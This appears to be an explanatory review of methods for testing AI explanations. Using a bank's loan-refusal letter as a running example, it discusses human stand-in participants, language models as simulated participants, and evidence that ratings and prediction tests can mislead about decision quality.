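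FDA is cautious because a mistake with a medical device can be dangerous, and a bank can reasonably be less strict about an early draft of a letter. The distinction between tests during development and the final test is still worth copying, because stand-ins can find faults while the design is easy to change, and the intended users can then test the finished version.

### Choosing the stand-ins

A tester can choose stand-ins in six steps:

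1. Write a profile of the intended users, covering their education, languages, disabilities, experience of the task, knowledge of AI and what the decision means for them.
2. Mark the traits that could change the answers to the test questions.
3. Turn each marked trait into a screening question.
4. Check knowledge with questions that have right answers.
5. Include at least one intended user if possible.
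6. Report who took part and how they still differ from the users.

Screening questions should not reveal who qualifies. *Are You a Real Software Engineer?* (2024), a guide to online recruitment, describes researchers who looked for software contributors on Prolific and found that participants tended to give misleading information to qualify.

The bank could list ten things, including applying for a loan, and ask people which they have done in the past two years, instead of asking directly whether they have applied for a loan.

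Self-description is unreliable even when people are honest. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that students' ratings of their own skill with generative AI did not predict how well they did on a science task with a language model. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026) accepts such ratings as a measure of confidence but not as proof of proficiency, since people may be overconfident or underconfident. Most available questionnaires have this weakness. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) cites a review that found 16 scales of AI literacy, only three of which measured performance. It also names two knowledge tests that a tester could use for screening, one by Hornberger and colleagues for university students and GLAT, a multiple-choice test on generative AI.

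Even questions that check knowledge need to be tested before use. *Do you really code?* (2021) tested 16 screening questions on a total of 249 people, including programmers with verified skills, people who could not program, and workers from a website for small paid tasks. It also tested how well the questions held up against cheating. The paper recommends only six of the 16 and advises against using untested screening questions.

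### Stand-ins for the applicant and the officer

Loan applicants vary widely in education, and some read the letter in a second language or with a screen reader. Most know little about lending or AI. Paid online participants who have recently applied for credit are a reasonable start, and people another lender has refused would be better. The bank should set quotas for education and first language. It should also recruit some people through a debt advice service or an organisation for blind people, because a website for paid studies may not reach them.

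For this group, the knowledge test has to exclude people who know too much rather than too little. Someone who can explain how lenders calculate a debt-to-income ratio knows more than most applicants and should not take part. Trainee loan officers should not take part either, even though the bank could easily find them.

The largest remaining difference is that the stand-ins have not lost anything. Provided they know the application isn't real, the bank can reduce this difference by having them enter their own income and debts, so that the explanation is about them. Their answers will still be better evidence of whether people can follow the letter than of whether refused applicants will accept it.

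The loan officer needs different stand-ins. Trainees can show whether the display is clear, and recently retired officers are better for spotting errors. The bank could screen either group by having them judge a few past applications with known outcomes and keeping the people who do about as well as its current officers. They should then receive the same introduction to the model that officers will get. The FDA recommends leaving some time between training and testing because people forget some of what they learn.

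Travis advises including at least one real user in any test with stand-ins and comparing the results. If a current officer ignores an explanation that all the trainees found helpful, the bank should find out why before it redesigns anything. If the officer agrees with the trainees, that is somewhat reassuring, although one officer may not be typical. The bank's report could then describe the mismatch in a sentence: "The participants were trainees with less than a year's experience, and none was responsible for the loans they approved."

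## The case for language models as stand-ins

Recruiting trainees and retired loan officers can take weeks, and a bank with 20 drafts of its refusal letter can't test them all on people. A language model could answer questions about all 20 in an afternoon. The researchers who recommend this still want human participants, but they would use models first to pick out the few explanations worth testing on people and to catch badly worded questions before anyone spends time on them.

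Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) make the fullest case in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*, based on their work at JPMorgan Chase. They point out that researchers usually measure a formal property of an explanation instead of questioning people. A program that writes counterfactual explanations, for example, may look for the fewest changes that would turn a refusal into an approval. The result can score well and still be advice that no applicant would follow. A language model at least has to use the explanation for something, such as predicting the next decision. On this argument, a model doesn't need to match people exactly, as long as it predicts human results better than formal measures do. That standard is sensible, but the paper doesn't compare models and formal measures directly.

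Other researchers stress how hard some users are to reach. Developers of a tool for clinicians may try it on lay people first to save the clinicians' time. *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs* (Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues, 2024) suggests getting that early feedback from a language model instead. *Co-constructing Explanations for AI Systems using Provenance* (2025) deals with systems that adapt their explanations to many kinds of user and many tasks. Since nobody can test every combination on people, it proposes that language models play the users, such as an AI engineer or a business strategist, while another model judges the conversations.

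### How to question a model

The method copies the design of a human experiment. To compare two refusal letters, the bank would take these steps:

1. Set the role. The loan prompt that Kenny and colleagues used begins, "Imagine you are a human applying for a loan."
2. Give worked examples. Human participants often go through a training phase, so the prompt has to contain the same material, such as five past applications with the decisions on them.
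3. Show one condition per prompt. Each prompt contains one of the two letters and is otherwise identical, because a model that saw both might judge the second by comparison with the first.
4. Write a control prompt, with the refusal but no explanation.
5. Ask the question and fix the form of the answer, such as a whole number from 1 to 7 in a marked place where a program can find it.
6. Repeat. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt, so one answer per condition is not enough. For a prediction test, the bank should use the same test cases in every condition, so that a hard case affects all of them equally.
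7. Average the answers in each condition and rank the conditions.

Kenny and colleagues suggest about 100 answers per condition as a starting point. In their data, samples of that size reproduced on average 93% of the pairwise orderings in a model's full results, and samples of 300 reproduced 97%. More answers therefore show more accurately how this model ranks the letters, but they can't bring its ranking closer to people's. 300 answers also aren't equivalent to 300 participants, because they show how much one model varies, which may have little to do with how much applicants differ.

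Small changes in a prompt's wording seem to matter little. When Kenny and colleagues replaced one to five words in each of 150 prompts with synonyms, the most frequent answer from OpenAI's GPT-5 mini stayed the same for 148 of them. They ran this test on only one model and one task, and they still recommend averaging over several versions of the prompt.

### Seven models repeat one experiment

The first attempt to repeat a human study of explanations with language models was made in 2024. In the original study, the psychologists Celar and Byrne compared counterfactual explanations with causal ones, which name a cause of the output. Some participants dealt with a familiar subject (whether a driver was over the alcohol limit) and others with an unfamiliar one (whether a chemical was safe). They rated how helpful the explanation was in 16 cases, predicted the system's output in 16 new cases,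 and said how confident they were.

Bombassei De Bona and colleagues gave these tasks to seven models, all of them now old. For each of the three tasks, they tested whether familiarity, the kind of explanation or the combination of the two affected the answers, which gave nine statistical conclusions to compare with the human study. The two best models, Qwen 2 72B and GPT-4o Mini, matched it on six. All seven models did best on the predictions and worst on confidence.

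Six out of nine is a weak result. Tossing a coin would get four or five right if each conclusion were simply "effect" or "no effect", and these were the best two of seven models. GPT-4o Mini's answers also only partly met the assumptions of the statistical test. The experiment is more useful as a guide to procedure. Averaging several runs improved agreement with the human study in 11 of 14 comparisons and reduced it in none. Leaving a model's earlier answers in the prompt, much as a person would remember their own, tended to help but made the results more variable. A larger model was not always better, since the small version of Llama 3 agreed with people more often than the large one.

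### One model predicts another

A tester can also limit a language model to task questions. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) had a language model predict another model's output from explanations of that other model, which is forward simulation without a human participant. The explanations listed concepts, which are broad ideas such as nursing or law that the model being explained had picked up from the words in a text. In one task, that model sorted short biographies by profession.

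The prompt first describes the task and may list the concepts that matter most to the system overall. It then shows 20 biographies with the system's output for each, sometimes with the concepts behind that output. Control prompts leave out both kinds of concepts. Finally, the prompt presents 20 new biographies without explanations, and the language model predicts the system's output for each. As in Hase and Bansal's test, the system had misclassified half of the cases.

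A test of explanations has to guard against a language model's prior knowledge, such as what a surgeon's biography looks like. When the prompt named the professions, GPT-4o mini did no better with explanations than without them, probably because it classified the biographies without using them. Poché and colleagues therefore replaced "surgeon" with a label such as "Class_0", and the explanations then clearly helped. However, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* later found that with such labels, an explanation can score well merely by revealing which profession each label stands for. A bank could similarly rename approval and refusal "A" and "B", with the same risk.

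The main attraction of language models as stand-ins is that they are cheap. Poché and colleagues ran more than 20,000 prompts through GPT-4o mini for about $7. Two of the five methods for extracting concepts ranked below giving no explanation, and two of Google's Gemini models produced a similar ranking, with the same method in first place. A developer who could afford to test only two or three methods on people would have reason to leave out the bottom two. But the three models could agree with each other and still differ from people, and Poché and colleagues acknowledge they have no proof that people would rank the methods the same way.

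### Fourteen models and five human studies

Kenny and colleagues did compare models with people, on a much larger scale than the 2024 experiment. They adapted five published human studies and ran them on 14 models, nine from OpenAI and Anthropic and five that anyone can download. For each model, they ranked the conditions by average result and compared this ranking with the human one using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are reversed.

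| Purpose of the explanation | What people did | What the models did | Average correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending films | Rated how likely they were to see a film | Rated a film with no title under six conditions, 77 times each | 0.76 |
| Teaching | Learned to judge who was over the alcohol limit | Learned an invented rule from five examples, then answered 300 questions per condition | 0.71 |
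| Helping people rely on an AI appropriately | Judged whether someone earned more than $50,000 | Judged 416 cases per condition | 0.67 |
| Improving a model | Edited the training data of a diabetes model | Made five attempts to do the same, usually in 100 runs per condition | 0.57 |
| Advising refused loan applicants | Rated their willingness to make the suggested changes | Rated 200 sets of changes for 39 applicants | 0.51 |

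The average over all models and studies was 0.65. Individual models ranged from 0.31 for Google's Gemma 3 27B to 0.88 for GPT-5 mini. GPT-5 mini's score is probably too high, because it was identified as the best model using the same five studies that the score is based on.

The teaching study shows that adapting a human experiment for language models can take a lot of work. *Features of Explainability* (2022), an earlier version of the human experiment, gives the wording of the conditions. The causal group read sentences such as "John is over the limit because he drank 4 units", the counterfactual group read that three units would have kept him under the limit, and the control group learned only that he was over it. Language models have probably seen the formula for blood alcohol, so Kenny and colleagues invented a rule with five unnamed features. Eight of the 14 models reproduced the human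 order exactly, with counterfactual explanations first, causal ones second and the control last.

Language models had more trouble with the diabetes task. In the human study, *EXMOS* (2024), healthcare experts each used one of three dashboards, which showed training-data statistics, the features and rules the model relied on, or both. They improved the model most with the combined dashboard. Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Claude 4.8 Opus scored −0.50 on this task, although both had reproduced the human order perfectly in the teaching and reliance studies. Gemma 3 27B scored −0.50 on teaching. A bank therefore can't assume that a model that does well on one task will do well on another.

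The task itself caused some of the trouble. Kenny and colleagues measured each attempt on only 116 cases, so a single case changed the accuracy by almost a percentage point. They examined the fourth attempt in 420 runs. It set a new best score in 40 of them, 19 times by exactly one case. About a fifth of the 420 responses also contradicted numbers or rules in the prompt.

The loan study is closest to the bank's problem, but its correlation doesn't compare the models' ratings with people's. The original materials were unavailable, so the models rated changes that people had never seen. Kenny and colleagues instead calculated how closely each model's willingness to make the changes followed the size of those changes. A score of 0.51 means that models, like the Japanese participants in the human study, generally preferred smaller changes. A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model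 is more like people, because the link in people was only moderate, and a model at 0.76 may follow size more closely than applicants would. The bank can also calculate the size of a change, a formal measure, without a language model. Without the loan study, the average for the other four studies is 0.68.

In the reliance study, as in the one with five anaesthetists, the control condition omitted both the AI's advice and the explanation. The comparison can therefore show whether models and people rank the conditions alike, but not how much an explanation adds.

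### When a model's ranking is right

A thermometer that always reads three degrees too high still shows which of two rooms is warmer. Kenny and colleagues use the same idea to explain how a model can rank explanations correctly while getting every score wrong. Let *H* be the average human result for an explanation, *M* the model's average result and *e* the model's error, so that *M* = *H* + *e*. For two explanations A and B,

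*M*(A) − *M*(B) = [*H*(A) − *H*(B)] + [*e*(A) − *e*(B)]

Suppose people do better with A, so the first bracket is positive. The model can reverse the order only if the second bracket is negative and larger in size than the first. The ranking is therefore certain to be right if

|*e*(A) − *e*(B)| < *H*(A) − *H*(B)

In words, the model's error may differ between the two explanations by less than the human gap between them. The size of the errors themselves doesn't matter. The human results from the teaching study, with invented errors for a model, show how this works:

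| Condition | People | Model's error | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | +12 | 75.6% |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | +15 | 76.4% |
| Control | 59.0% | +14 | 73.0% |

The model's accuracy is at least 12 points too high in every condition, yet it correctly ranks both explanations above the control. Its errors for the counterfactual explanation and the control differ by 2 points, which is less than the 4.6-point gap between people's results. But it ranks the two explanations in the wrong order, because its errors for them differ by 3 points and people's results differ by only 2.2. If the error had been +15 points in every condition, the whole ranking would have been correct.

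Breaking the condition doesn't always reverse the order. If the errors had been +15 for the counterfactual explanation and +12 for the causal one, they would still have differed by 3 points, but the model would have exaggerated the human gap instead of reversing it.

A tester can't check the condition in advance, because measuring the human gap requires testing people, but can still use it to decide which comparisons to give to a model. Two very different explanations, such as a counterfactual and a table of feature attributions, are more likely to produce a large human gap than two wordings of the same letter. Kenny and colleagues found some support for this in 26 pairs of conditions, where more models tended to reproduce the human order when the human gap was larger (a correlation of 0.54). However, the pairs overlap, and 14 come from the film study. Still, if the bank's 20 drafts differ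 only by a sentence or two, a model is a poor way to choose among them.

### How much the correlations show

Three of the five studies (teaching, reliance and model improvement) rank only three conditions, which makes a correlation of 0.5 easy to reach. For *n* conditions without ties, the formula is

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences in rank) / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

Three conditions can be ranked in six ways. The ranking that matches the human one scores 1, two others score 0.5, two score −0.5, and the reverse scores −1. A random ranking would therefore be exactly right one time in six and score 0.5 or better half the time, so a single model's score of 0.5 on one of these studies is hardly evidence that it ranks conditions as people do.

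The results are more convincing across all 14 models. Eight matched the human order of the teaching conditions exactly, and 13 scored at least 0.5. If each model had ranked the conditions at random, about two would have matched exactly and seven would have scored at least 0.5. But models learn from much of the same text, and several of these came from the same company, so their rankings may not be independent. The film study is a harder test because a random order of its six conditions would score 0.76 or more only about one time in 20.

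Kenny and colleagues report a 95% interval with each correlation. They calculated it by drawing 10,000 random samples from a model's own answers and correlating each with the human ranking. The interval shows how much the result might change if they questioned the same model again in the same way. For GPT-5 in the teaching study, the correlation is 1.00 and the interval runs from 1.00 to 1.00, which means only that GPT-5 kept ranking the three conditions in the same order.

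The calculation treats the human ranking as if it were known exactly. In the teaching study, people's average scores were only 2.2 and 2.4 points apart, and another group of participants might have produced a different order. GPT-5 would then have scored 0.5 or worse with the same answers. The intervals also leave out uncertainty about the choice of studies and how well the adaptations match the originals. The interval for the average of 0.65, from 0.54 to 0.67, is therefore too narrow as a guide to how well models would predict the next human study.

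Two choices may also have affected the average. Kenny and colleagues moved a second reliance task to an appendix after seeing how accurately models did it without help. They also left out a second measure of the loan advice, which counted how many features would have to change but ignored the size of each change. They give reasonable grounds for both choices and publish the results, but a tester who wants an unbiased average should make such choices beforehand.

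The researchers recommend starting with GPT or large Qwen models, checking the ranking with models from different families and then, if possible, testing the best candidates on people. The bank could use a model's ranking to help decide which letters to test first, but it would be unwise to discard a promising letter only because one model ranked it second.

### Testing the questions themselves

Language models can also look for faults in a questionnaire, which doesn't require them to answer as people would. *UNEXPECTEDPARROTS* (Hazra, Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that gives a draft questionnaire to 50 simulated participants of different ages, occupations and backgrounds. The model writes out its reasoning before each answer, and a second model searches this reasoning for signs that a question is ambiguous. The researcher then decides what to change.

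One draft question was how often, in the past 30 days, people had come across online content made or altered with AI. A simulated participant who knew little about AI reasoned that they wouldn't recognise such content and answered "Not sure". Another, who knew a lot about AI, expected to notice more and answered "Often". Both had reasoned about their ability to spot AI content, but the question was about how much of it they had seen.

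Hazra and colleagues argue that a question with four incompatible readings is a bad question, no matter who came up with the readings. This is persuasive because the researcher can check a suggested misreading by rereading the question. For example, one simulated applicant might take the statement "I understand why the bank refused my application" to ask whether the letter gave a reason, and another might take it to ask whether the reason was fair. The tester can see that both readings are possible and reword the statement, even if no real applicant would have reasoned exactly as the simulated ones did.

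Hazra and colleagues tested the tool on a survey about AI-generated misinformation that one of them had designed. They compared the tool's criticisms with those of six paid participants and of a language model that read the survey without simulating anyone. Four of the researchers rated each criticism from 0 (wrong or irrelevant) to 3 (serious). The tool's criticisms averaged 2.44, the plain model's 2.31 and the participants' 1.53. The difference between the tool and the plain model was not significant, but the tool found 49 moderate or serious problems that the plain model missed, while the plain model found 11 that the tool missed.

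Some of that advantage may not come from simulation. The tool used Claude Opus 4.8 to write its criticisms, while the plain model was the older Claude Opus 4.6. The raters were also judging their own tool. The six participants only wrote comments, so the comparison doesn't show how the tool would do against a researcher who watches real people think aloud.

Twelve experienced researchers then tried the tool on their own studies. One, who was surveying women in Ethiopia about digital finance, had drafted a question about whether a wife could use her husband's phone. The tool flagged that many of the women were widowed or had never married, and suggested asking who controlled the phone they borrowed. Some other criticisms were less useful. When the researchers changed the tool's rating of how serious a problem was, they lowered it 199 times and raised it 51 times. Of the 11 who reported how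 long the review took, five said it took longer than reviewing the study alone would have, and four said it saved time.

A researcher who studies people in India complained that the simulated participants resembled a stereotype from the 1980s, but found their criticisms accurate. A stereotyped participant can expose a real ambiguity, but the model may never produce the misreadings of people whose circumstances are missing from its training data. If many applicants are recent immigrants, the bank should also ask a few of them to read the questions aloud and explain what they think each one means.

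## Whether ratings and test scores predict good decisions

A bank that asks loan officers to rate an explanation or predict the model's decisions usually wants to know whether the explanation will help them approve fewer bad loans and turn away fewer good customers. Ratings and prediction scores are much easier to collect than evidence about the officers' decisions. If the same explanations did best on all three measures, the bank could rely on ratings and prediction scores.

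### Two ways to explain a meal

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 24 pictures of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of each meal's nutrients. The researchers made it answer correctly for 18 of the 24 meals (75%).

One kind of explanation showed four other meals that the AI had classed as similar. The other listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised, which the researchers describe as the general rules behind its answer. Either kind could expose a mistake, as when one list named avocados and bacon but the plate held apples and beets.

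In the first online experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. They saw each meal's true fat content and an explanation, which used examples for half of the meals and ingredient lists for the other half. In the second experiment, 102 people decided for themselves whether each meal had a given level of fat. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with one kind of explanation and then the other, 19 saw the answers alone, and 18 had no AI.

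| | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Share who preferred it | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Deciding with the AI's help** | | |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Share who preferred it | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

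People who predicted the AI's answers trusted and preferred the examples, while people who made the decisions trusted and preferred the ingredient lists. Yet the decision-makers caught more of the AI's errors when they were shown the examples. If a developer had relied on the decision-makers' ratings, they would have chosen the lists, and users would have accepted more wrong answers. Relying on the prediction scores would have led the developer to conclude that the choice didn't matter.

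The effects were modest. Buçinca and colleagues don't report standardised effect sizes, but their test statistics imply differences of about 0.17 standard deviations for trust in the prediction task, 0.30 for trust in the decision task, and 0.33 for catching errors. Each person encountered three errors with each kind of explanation, so a gap of 15 percentage points means that the examples helped the average person catch about half an error more.

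Buçinca and colleagues think differences in effort explain the reversal. People who had to predict the AI's answers from its explanations had to study them, and they preferred the kind that took less thought. People deciding about a meal could skip the explanation and accept the AI's answer. The researchers suspect that people skipped the ingredient lists more often, and that they may also have thought an AI with more demanding explanations was more competent.

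A third study weakly supports this account. Eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the same decisions in person while thinking aloud. Eight of them preferred the examples, as people had in the prediction task. Having to talk may have made them engage more with the explanations, but graduate students may also have different preferences from online workers. A bank can still use thinking aloud to find confusing wording, but it should be careful about using it to predict which display busy officers will use well.

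In the two online experiments, only the people who predicted the AI's output knew the true fat content, not those who made decisions. The explanations in the decision task also referred to the AI's recommendation. Either difference could have contributed to the reversal, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of asking for a prediction instead of a decision.

### Explanations with no content

One reason to doubt ratings is that people may respond to the presence of an explanation without taking in what it says. In 1978, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues had a researcher ask to go first at a library copying machine. When the favour was small, 60% of people agreed if the researcher gave no reason, 94% if the researcher claimed to be in a rush, and 93% if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which added no information.

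Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, tested the same idea with a mock-up of a diet app. Thirty people with a background in IT used it to plan meals for a mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended salad for lunch. One group got no explanations. Another got empty ones, for example that the app needed the mother's details because they were "necessary for the algorithm". The third group got explanations of how the app used her details and how certain its recommendations were.

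| Out of 10 people in each group | No explanation | Empty explanation | Real explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 | 9 | 10 |
| Felt they understood how it reached its results | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| Chose the salad | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The empty explanations apparently changed what people did as well as what they said. All four people in that group who chose the salad said they had put the best result for the mother above her tastes. Each group had only ten people, and Eiband and colleagues describe the results without testing them statistically. The salad also wasn't clearly a bad choice, so the study suggests that empty text increases reliance but doesn't show that it leads to worse decisions.

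In an experiment by Lakkaraju and Bastani, cited by Buçinca and colleagues, people trusted a biased model almost ten times more when its explanations were misleading than when they truthfully revealed the bias. Anyone choosing between these explanations by trust ratings would have picked the misleading ones.

Other studies suggest that people do notice the content of explanations, at least when it looks wrong. In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) found that people underestimated the accuracy of an image classifier when its explanations made little sense to them. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to pick out winning songs from the Eurovision Song Contest. Fewer followed the AI when it gave plausible but unfaithful explanations than when it gave none. People in these studies could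 check an explanation against the picture or their own view of the song, whereas Eiband and colleagues' participants had little to check theirs against. A refused loan applicant is in much the same position as Eiband's participants.

Explanations do not reliably raise trust either. In *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025), trust scores rose whether the explanation consisted of rules, pictures or plain language. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), explanations did not raise trust in any condition, and they lowered it for the most accurate classifier. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026), a study of software that acts on goals and beliefs, full explanations lowered trust compared with none. The researchers suggest that the explanations may have been too long or complex. Explanations of why the software did one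 thing instead of another produced more trust, but people did not consistently prefer them. Preference ratings and trust ratings can therefore lead to different choices of design.

### Feeling that one understands

People also tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated things, such as bicycles and tides, until someone asks them for details. Psychologists call this the illusion of explanatory depth. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for it in a setting close to the bank's. Participants played private lenders and studied a table of 16 loan requests, each with a model's estimate of the default risk. Colours showed how far each detail of a request had raised or lowered the estimate, a form of feature attribution.

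The researchers ran the study online with 107 people and, in a slightly shorter form, by video call with 40 others under a moderator. Participants rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points:

| After this step | Online | With a moderator |
|---|---|---|
| Studying the estimates without explanations | 4.33 | not included |
| Studying them with explanations | 4.75 | 4.60 |
| Writing out how the model works | 4.61 | 3.95 |
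| Answering eight prediction questions | 4.63 | 4.10 |
| Seeing their results | 3.64 | 3.73 |

Seeing the test results lowered the ratings in both groups, but taking the test did not. The online group's final rating was lower than the one they gave before seeing any explanation. The lower rating was reasonable, since they had answered an average of 2.66 questions correctly and guessing would have given 1.86.

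Writing out an explanation lowered participants' ratings significantly only when a moderator was present. Those participants spent nearly 11 minutes on it, while those online spent less than seven. A bank that wants more realistic ratings could ask officers to write down how the model works, but they would have to make a serious effort. Showing officers their test results before they give a rating is more reliable, but a bank that has those results needs the ratings less.

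Ratings can also be too low. *Better Together?* (2024) describes earlier research in which very detailed explanations improved people's test results but lowered their ratings of their own understanding. The researchers suggest that people rate their understanding relative to the information they see. An officer who sees three factors may feel that she understands everything, while a colleague who sees 30 knows more but is aware of how much he has missed. The researchers propose also asking people how much information they think there is.

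Both errors make ratings a poor guide to who understands. In the curve experiment by Baer and colleagues, ratings correlated with prediction scores only when the explanations were fully correct, at 0.28 to 0.43. Even then, the correlation came mainly from people who predicted well. It was close to zero among those who got fewer than 16 of 20 predictions right, so ratings were least informative about the poor predictors a tester would most want to identify.

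### Written explanations that scored well

A language model can turn a table of feature attributions into readable prose, and such texts get high marks for clarity and plausibility. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues reported in *Quality Without Usefulness* (May 2026) that the texts did not help with any of five tasks. The judges were not people but two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, which had also written the explanations. The high marks also came from language models, in an earlier study where GPT-4o's texts averaged 4.29 out of 5 and DeepSeek-R1's averaged 4.66.

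The explanations concerned forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. In every task, the judges saw the feature attributions and the data behind the forecast. The researchers varied whether the judges also saw the text.

| Task | Correct without the text | Correct with it |
|---|---|---|
| Judge how far off a forecast is | 41.7% | 39.2% |
| The same task, repeated to include a placebo text | 45.0% | 47.9% |
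| Predict how the forecast changes when an input changes | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| Judge a new forecast after studying five others | 36.4% | 40.5% |
| Recognise forecasts made from corrupted data | 30.0% | 15.0% |

Only the last difference was statistically significant. The researchers had replaced recent electricity use with figures that did not fit the season, and the texts described the resulting forecasts as if nothing were wrong. The judges were poor at spotting these faulty forecasts without the texts, and the texts halved the share they spotted. Deciding whether to rely on a forecast is also the closest of the five tasks to a loan officer's job.

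The other four results are weaker evidence that the texts were useless. In the third task, for example, the data are consistent with anything from somewhat lower odds of a correct answer to more than double the odds. The judges also had the attributions as numbers, so the text mostly repeated what they already knew. A loan officer who can't interpret "debts: −14" might gain more from a sentence about it.

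Lukassen and colleagues also conclude that a text raises confidence whatever its content. As a placebo, they gave the judges texts about the wrong week. Average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a text, 3.90 with the placebo and 3.95 with the right text. The difference between the placebo and no text just missed statistical significance (p = 0.051), so this conclusion is less secure than the result for corrupted data. The researchers think fluent prose might reassure people even more easily, but they have not tested this.

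### What ratings are still good for

Defenders of ratings can reply that acceptance matters in itself, because an explanation can't improve the decisions of an officer who refuses to read it. Buçinca and colleagues accept that preference and trust may predict whether people pay attention to an AI and follow its advice, and they recommend using ratings alongside measures of performance. A low rating is a good reason to look for a problem, but a high rating is much weaker evidence that an explanation works.

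The measures sometimes agree. In Buçinca and colleagues' decision task, people with explanations trusted the AI more than people who saw only its answers, found it more helpful and felt they understood it better. They also got 74% of answers correct, compared with 68%. Ratings were therefore a correct guide to whether to explain at all, but not to the harder question of which explanation to use. Even with explanations, people scored slightly lower than the 75% they would have got by following the AI every time.

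A comparison of only two designs can't settle whether ratings usually agree with decisions. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) found that adding a language model's written explanation to a chart raised ratings of understanding and trust, and that people who felt they understood more also tended to trust more. The ratings can't show whether those increases came with better decisions or resembled the trust that the diet app gained from empty text.

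The study of meals used one easy task, a simulated AI and paid online workers, so its results may not hold for decisions about loans. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments with almost the same set-up and got the same main results, which makes chance an unlikely explanation but doesn't show that the results apply to loans. However, ratings and performance also diverged for the fraud analysts and for the people who matched news summaries to articles.

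There is much less evidence against prediction tests. It comes mainly from the meal study, in which two explanations with equal prediction scores led to different decisions. This shows that a prediction test can miss an important difference, but not that explanations with higher scores generally fail to improve decisions.

### An explanation's worth as better decisions

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) argue in *Explanations are a Means to an End* that researchers should stop looking for a substitute and define an explanation's value by the decisions it improves. They cite a meta-analysis of 370 results on AI-assisted decisions, which found that adding explanations did not significantly improve the decisions. Such a result is hard to interpret without knowing how much improvement was possible.

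The first step in their method is to specify the decision. The loan officer can approve or refuse, and the unknown fact is whether the applicant will repay. The bank then sets a value for each outcome. Suppose it gains €1,000 if it makes a loan and the customer repays, loses €3,000 if the customer does not, and gains nothing if it refuses. Suppose also that 80 of every 100 applicants would repay.

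| | Good loans approved | Bad loans approved | Average gain per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everybody | 80 | 20 | €200 |
| Officers with the model's score | 74 | 10 | €440 |
| Officers with the score and an explanation | 74 | 8 | €500 |
| Best possible use of the information | 72 | 3 | €630 |

Guo and colleagues define three values, which the bank can calculate from this table:

- The theoretic value is the best possible result minus the best result from treating every applicant alike, or €630 − €200 = €430. If this were close to zero, no explanation could help much, and the bank should test on a different task.
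- The human-complementary value is the best possible result minus the best result anyone could get from the officers' unaided decisions alone. Here that means simply following those decisions, so the value is €630 − €440 = €190. This is the room for improvement that the officers have left.
- The behavioural value is what the explanation adds when officers use it, or €500 − €440 = €60.

The explanation therefore achieves a little under a third of the possible improvement. Measuring the €60 requires an experiment that assigns the explanation at random. The bank can estimate the other two values beforehand from past applications and the officers' decisions on them, and skip the experiment if there is little to gain. If officers know things that the model does not, such as which local employer is about to close, the best possible result has to include that knowledge too.

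An ideal decision-maker would gain nothing from most explanations. The bank calculates the explanation from the application and the model's output, which the officer already has. Guo and colleagues prove that someone who used that information perfectly would decide equally well without the explanation. It can help real officers only because they overlook information or weigh it badly, so its value depends on what those particular officers miss, which neither ratings nor prediction scores measure directly.

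Guo and colleagues applied the method to two published experiments. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews, which they were not very good at alone. Highlighted words raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points and similar examples by 8. Random highlights raised it by 7, which is a strong argument for including a placebo. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and explanations changed their accuracy by −2 to +1 points. Most of those explanations contained almost no useful information that people had not already used in their own judgements, so the researchers could have predicted the poor result before running the experiment.

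The account is convincing for loan officers, whose job is to make decisions, but less so for refused applicants. Jessica Hullman's blog post *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?* treats the applicant as someone deciding whether to put effort into changing the application. But several readers replied that explanations also serve accountability and respect. In their view, a bank may owe the applicant a reason even if it doesn't improve any decision.

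One reader gave an example that also applies to loan officers. Suppose an explanation reveals that the model gave a transgender applicant a lower score because being transgender made their job less secure. An officer might approve the loan on principle, and under the bank's formula this would be a mistake if the applicant later defaulted. Hullman agreed that a fuller account should cover cases where the formula leaves out something that matters. Until then, the method measures an explanation's value only for the goals written into the formula.

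### An experiment that would settle it

With only two explanations, a coin toss would pick the better one half the time, so a decisive experiment needs more. Ten explanations of the same loan model, for example, would give 45 pairs to compare. They should range from good to poor, and the experiment should also include a placebo and a control condition that shows only the model's score. The model should be a real one that makes its own mistakes.

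The researchers would randomly assign people to one of two groups. The first would take the usual test, predicting the model's decisions and rating the explanation. The second would decide on loan applications with known outcomes, using values for good and bad loans that the researchers had set beforehand. The groups would be separate because questions about an explanation can make people study it more closely than they would at work, as may have happened when people thought aloud.

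The main result would be how strongly the first group's ratings and prediction scores correlate, across the ten explanations, with the quality of the second group's decisions. A strong correlation would justify using ratings and prediction scores to choose explanations for this kind of task, instead of testing decisions each time. The second group could also take the prediction test after deciding. This would show whether individuals who predict well also decide well, a separate question that matters more to a bank that wants to know which officers need training.

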